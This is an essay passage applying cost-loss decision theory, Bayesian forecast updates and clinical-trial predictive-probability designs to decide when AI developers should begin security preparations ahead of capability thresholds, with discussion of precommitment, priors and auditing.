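*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss (C/L = 10%), which is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds 10%. At that ratio, a developer with the plug-in forecast of 2% from the straight-line example would wait, and one with the predictive forecast of 14% would prepare. The choice of forecast matters only if C/L is between 2% and 14%. At 1% both developers would prepare, and at 20% both would wait, so it makes sense to estimate the ratio before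 trying to improve the forecast.

C should include only the extra cost of preparing now, because security work is still useful if a model crosses the threshold a year later than expected, unlike hurricane precautions, which are wasted if the storm misses. If the work costs 10 units and the developer will almost certainly need it within two years, starting early may add only 1 unit in interest and upkeep. When L is 100, C/L is then 1%, and even the plug-in forecast justifies starting.

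The model also assumes that whoever pays the cost C suffers the loss L. A developer pays for its own security, but most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. If the true ratio C/L is 10% and the developer counts only a tenth of the loss, it will calculate a ratio of 100% and never prepare. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the ratio.

Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, used the rule to evaluate real forecasts of severe flu seasons in the United States. One of their forecasting models, CU-BMA (BMA stands for Bayesian model averaging), covered seven seasons, one of them severe. With a cost-loss ratio of 10% and L set to 100, a health agency that relied on the historical frequency of 32% would have prepared every year, at a total cost of 70. With CU-BMA's probabilities,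 it would have prepared twice, including the severe year, at a cost of 20. With perfect foresight, it would have prepared only in the severe year, at a cost of 10.

CU-BMA was the most valuable of the seven models that Gerlee and colleagues ranked when value was averaged over a wide range of ratios, and five of the others were less valuable than the historical frequency. One severe season is far too little evidence to show that model averaging caused this success. But the models' value was not clearly related to their log-score ranking, so a developer should check what its past forecasts would have led it to do as well as how they scored.

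### An update with two curves

Return to the slow curve, which gives a crossing probability of 5%, and the fast curve, which gives 60%. With equal weights the combined probability is 32.5%. Suppose a new evaluation result is four times as likely under the fast curve as under the slow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, so the fast curve's weight rises from 50% to 80%, and the combined probability becomes

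0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

This calculation holds each curve's forecast fixed. In practice, the developer would also refit both curves, and a high result would usually raise their forecasts.

If C/L is 10%, the developer should have been preparing already. The combined probability would fall to 10% only if the fast curve's weight fell to one eleventh, which requires a result ten times as likely under the slow curve as under the fast one.

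Evidence that strong can be hard to get from a test that the model fails. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of harmless outputs should lower the odds that a model is dangerous rather than a safer one with half the rate of harmful outputs. If the dangerous model's rate is 1%, dividing the odds by ten takes 458 harmless outputs in a row, and if it is 0.1%, about 4,600. A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. If an expert attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attack divides the odds by nine.

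### Whether to wait for one more evaluation

Suppose the next evaluation will come out either high or low. A high result has an 80% chance under the fast curve and a 20% chance under the slow one, and a low result has the reverse. The crossing probability is then 49% after a high result and 16% after a low one. At a ratio of 10%, the developer should prepare after either result, so waiting for the evaluation has no value for this decision.

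At a ratio of 30%, with L again set to 100, the evaluation is worth 7 units. Preparing now costs 30. If the developer waits, it has a 50% chance of a high result, after which it prepares at a cost of 30, and a 50% chance of a low result, after which it accepts an expected loss of 16. Waiting therefore costs 23 on average, 7 less than preparing now, provided that the delay doesn't make preparation more expensive.

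Usually it does. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss model to this case. It is better to act now if

C₂ < qC₁ + (1 − q)rL

where C₂ is the cost of acting now, C₁ is the cost of acting after the next forecast, q is the probability that the next forecast will justify acting, and r is the probability of the bad outcome if it doesn't. In the example, q is 50% and r is 16%, so the developer should prepare now only if waiting would raise the cost from 30 to more than 44. In tests on real temperature forecasts, Jewson and colleagues' method mostly led to better decisions than simpler ones, though the best simple method sometimes beat it. The method requires knowing how much forecasts typically change between one issue and the next. Weather services have long records of this, but AI developers have hardly any.

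The developer in the opening example needs eight months for its security work. If it reviews its forecast every three months, delaying the decision by one review could leave a dangerous model unprotected between months eight and eleven. It should therefore use the probability of crossing by month eleven, and L should be the loss from those three months.

If a developer can prepare in stages, starting can be worthwhile even when p is below C/L. Suppose that the full work costs 40 units and that the developer must begin now to finish in time. With p at 32.5%, the simple rule is to do nothing, which has an expected loss of 32.5. But if the first stage costs only 5, the developer can complete it, wait for the evaluation, and pay the other 35 only if the result is high. If a high result has a probability of 0.5 and the expected loss after a low result is 16, the expected cost of this plan is 5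 + 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 16 = 30.5. That is less than the 32.5 from doing nothing or the 40 from doing all the work.

Irreversible actions call for the opposite caution. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, whatever later evaluations show. If withholding the weights would mean a loss of 40 units, the simple rule is to publish today, at an expected loss of 32.5. Evaluating first and publishing only after a low result reduces the expected loss to 28. The developer should therefore wait for the evaluation unless the delay itself adds a loss of more than 4.5 units.

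The same reasoning applies to how long to keep testing one model. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the 97% interval for the score is narrow enough. In nine trials, the software saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts and hardly changed the scores. When a model almost never succeeds, the software keeps testing for longer because a shorter test could miss a rare success. However, a narrow interval is not always necessary or sufficient for a decision. If the threshold is a 30% pass rate, an interval from 60% to 80% is enough to conclude that the model has crossed it, but a narrower interval from 28% to 32% is not.

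### When a forecast keeps moving the same way

In the two-outcome example, the forecast is equally likely to rise to 49% or fall to 16%, and the average of the two is the present forecast, 32.5%. As in the straight-line example, the forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its present value. This is because a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, who expected to assign a probability of 40% later would already have reason to assign it now.

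The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI with each impressive new model. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. If they expected a model that good, and expected to be more worried when it arrived, they should have been more worried beforehand.

The expected change in a coherent forecast is zero, but the most likely change can still have a known direction. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of crossing a threshold each month. The probability that it crosses within a year starts at 21.5%. After a month without a crossing, the probability that it crosses in the remaining 11 months is 19.9%, and this keeps falling each month unless the model crosses. The small chance of a jump to 100% balances the many small declines, so a long run of declines is not a sign of error.

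Large changes in a forecast are more informative, as with Cotra's revision in March. At most about a tenth of coherent 5% forecasts should ever reach 50%, so if half of a developer's 5% forecasts do, the developer set them too low. Revisions to forecast dates give similar evidence. If each revision were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row towards an earlier date would be only about 3%. After such a run, the developer should check whether its curves rise too slowly or its list lacks a faster one. Once it has corrected the forecast, it should no longer expect the next revision to go the same way.

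### Predictive probability in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used rules of this kind for years. During a trial, they calculate the probability that it will succeed if it runs to the end, and stop it early if that probability is too low. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* describes this as one of the most standard uses of Bayesian statistics in submissions to regulators.

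Lee and Liu (2008), in *A predictive probability design for phase II cancer clinical trials*, work through a trial with a maximum of 40 patients. The trial succeeds if, at the end, there is more than a 90% probability that the response rate exceeds 60%. So far, 16 of 23 patients have responded. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Combine the 16 responses with a weak prior to get a distribution for the response rate.
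2. Use it to find the probability of each possible number of responses among the 17 remaining patients.
3. Work out which of those numbers would make the trial a success. Here it takes at least 12.
4. Add up their probabilities.

The answer is about 57%. The researchers would stop only below 10%, so the trial continues.

A plug-in calculation, which treats 16/23 as the true response rate, gives 58%, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here. The choice matters when success looks unlikely. If only 14 of the 23 patients had responded, the trial would need 14 more responses from the last 17. It would stop under the plug-in probability of about 5% but continue under the predictive probability of about 11%.

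Lee and Liu also checked how often their rule would make mistakes. For a lung cancer trial, they compared it with a standard design that has one chance to stop early. Both designs enrolled at most 36 patients and had about a 9% chance of accepting a useless treatment and about a 90% chance of accepting a good one. The predictive rule stopped trials of useless treatments early 86% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard design, but reduced average enrollment by less than one patient. In a tongue cancer example, it reduced average enrollment by about four.

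The rule's chance of accepting a useless lung cancer treatment stayed at about 9% when results were checked after every ten patients instead of every one. Ending the trial unexpectedly after 20 patients had a larger effect, cutting the chance of accepting a good treatment to 75%.

I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that ran from 2010 to 2022, used predictive probabilities to choose among 23 experimental therapies. The main outcome was whether any invasive cancer remained at surgery. According to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, a therapy "graduated" if it had at least an 85% predictive probability of beating the control treatment in a hypothetical later trial with 300 patients. It had to reach that level in at least one of ten patient groups, which the designers had defined by tumour markers.

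*Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (Berry, 2025) describes I-SPY 2, a trial Berry designed. Every month, the team updated the probabilities and assigned more patients to the therapies that were doing well for their type of tumour. Nine therapies graduated, and regulators have since approved four of them for breast cancer. One graduate, neratinib, had an estimated success rate of 56% in its best group, compared with 33% for the control.

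The 85% forecast was about tumours at surgery in a trial that nobody ran. Approval also depends on longer-term results and on companies' decisions, so four approvals out of nine doesn't mean that the forecast was overconfident. Developers will have the same difficulty if they forecast benchmark scores and then judge the forecasts by real-world harm.

### What trials have that AI forecasts lack

Clinical trial designers fix the outcome, the maximum number of patients and the stopping rule before the first patient enrols. They can also treat patients as exchangeable, but successive AI models aren't, and the tasks may change from one model to the next. A developer also controls how it trains its next model and when that model appears, whereas doctors can't redesign a drug halfway through a trial.

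*Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* describes how researchers reorganized the I-SPY 2 trial after standard treatment for some tumour types became so effective that they also wanted to find equally good drugs with fewer side effects. In the original trial, they reused results from earlier control patients, but adjusted them for changes over time and gave them less weight. AI evaluators could make a similar adjustment when they combine results from old and new task suites.

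The method applies most directly to testing a single model. If a threshold is 25 passes on 50 fixed tasks, an evaluator who has run 20 of them in random order can use Lee and Liu's calculation almost unchanged. That would save testing time, but it wouldn't give the months of warning needed for security work.

### Is a fixed formula easier to audit?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a rule that an auditor could check with simple arithmetic. A company crosses the threshold if its newest model improves on the previous one at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, and the two models are at least three months apart. With a baseline of 15 index points a year, the newest model would have to gain about 19 points in three months, which measurement noise would almost never produce.

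The rule's simplicity has drawbacks. A company that released a model every two months could never cross the threshold, however fast it progressed, so the paper adds a version that compares each model with one at least three months older. A company whose progress only tripled wouldn't cross the threshold under either version. The rule also takes effect only once the much better model exists, which is too late to begin eight months of work.

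Auditors can check a predictive forecast by rerunning it if the developer publishes the program and data. Judging whether the developer chose reasonable curves and priors is harder. But a plug-in rule involves many of the same choices, such as the starting year for the fit, which differs between METR's two doubling times.

A developer can also do the complicated calculation first and publish a simple rule. In the straight-line example, a seventh model that scored 0.7 units above the line would raise the crossing probability to about 22%. If C/L were 20%, the developer could announce that it would start preparing if the seventh model scored at least that far above the line. An auditor would then only have to compare the model's score with a published number. Lee and Liu's method produces a list of such rules for doctors, who stop the lung cancer trial if they see no responses in the first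 10 patients, only one in the first 17, only two in the first 21, and so on.

### Using uncertainty as an excuse

Fixing C/L in advance removes most of a developer's freedom to use a wide distribution to justify whatever decision it prefers. Otherwise, a cautious developer could point to the small chance of crossing next month, and a hurried one to the chance of not crossing for years. If the central forecast is below the threshold, extra width raises the crossing probability, as it did from 2% to 14% and then to 35% in the straight-line example. If the central forecast is above the threshold, extra width lowers the probability, but never below 50% as long as the median stays above the threshold, so it can't justify delay at a ratio of 10%. Widening the forecast is much more likely to cause false alarms.

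The simple rule doesn't account for false alarms making people less likely to respond to later warnings. When C/L is 10%, it can be worth preparing even if nine out of ten alarms prove false, but people may stop responding long before the tenth. Roulston and Smith (2004) show in *The boy who cried wolf* that when false alarms have this effect, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than C/L. This is less of a problem for security work that will be useful later anyway than for a delayed release, which the company's staff and investors may resent if the danger doesn't appear.

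Others object to using a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. In its example, one side of a die has a star and three others might. The evidence supports a *belief* of 1/6 that a star will come up, but the *plausibility* is 4/6. A developer could use these two values as bounds, preparing if even the lower one exceeds C/L and waiting if even the upper one falls short. If C/L lies between the bounds, the developer would still have to make a judgement, and the bounds may be too far apart to help.

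*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) avoids averaging. In its model, a regulator commits to a rule, such as pausing capability research and moving the computing power to safety research. The rule's guarantee must hold even at the lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator can't rule out. Similar reasoning about the two curves would use the fast curve's 60% instead of the average of 32.5%, so at a ratio of 50% a developer would prepare where the averaged forecast would have it wait. This protects better against a mistaken weight, but leads to more unnecessary preparation if the slow curve is right. Someone also has to decide which possibilities to rule out, and a developer with an interest in the answer could abuse that choice as easily as it could abuse a prior.

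### Who chooses the priors, and when

In the two-curve example, widening one parameter's prior could move the crossing probability from 33% to 10% or to 55%. So a developer that wanted to avoid expensive security work could probably find a defensible prior that let it wait.

One remedy is to commit to several priors in advance. *Pragmatic, randomized, blinded trial to shorten pharmacologic treatment of newborns*, the plan for a trial in babies with opioid withdrawal, requires the researchers to calculate the probability of success halfway through under neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic priors. A developer could do the same with a neutral prior, one that favours slow progress and one that favours fast progress, and let outsiders choose them. It should also state what it will do if the resulting probabilities fall on both sides of C/L, for example that it will prepare if two of the three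 exceed it.

Before seeing the next result, the developer could register the following with an outside body:

- the task suite and its version, and how it will handle a change of suite
- the curves, priors and method of weighting
- the ratio C/L and the action that follows
- the dates of scheduled revisions, and events that trigger an extra one, such as a new model

The developer should also simulate the rule before adopting it, as trial designers do. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* recommends choosing the stopping probability by simulating how often each candidate would lead to a wrong decision. For the two curves with a ratio of 30%, suppose the developer will see three independent evaluations like the one above. It will end up preparing if at least two are high, which happens about 90% of the time if the fast curve is right and 10% of the time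 if the slow one is. If a 10% chance of missing fast progress is too high, the developer can lower the ratio or add evaluations before committing to the rule.

A developer can't anticipate everything when it registers its curves, and one that registered them before reasoning models arrived would have needed to change them. Developers can allow for this by dating and explaining every amendment and continuing to publish the forecast from the old version. Outsiders could then see how much of a change in the forecast came from new results and how much from the amendment.

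Exceptions need limits too. In a diabetes drug trial that Berry helped design, an algorithm chose the doses, and the monitoring board could overrule it only for safety reasons. A developer could similarly let its executives start preparations earlier than the registered rule requires, but make them get an outside body's agreement to start later.
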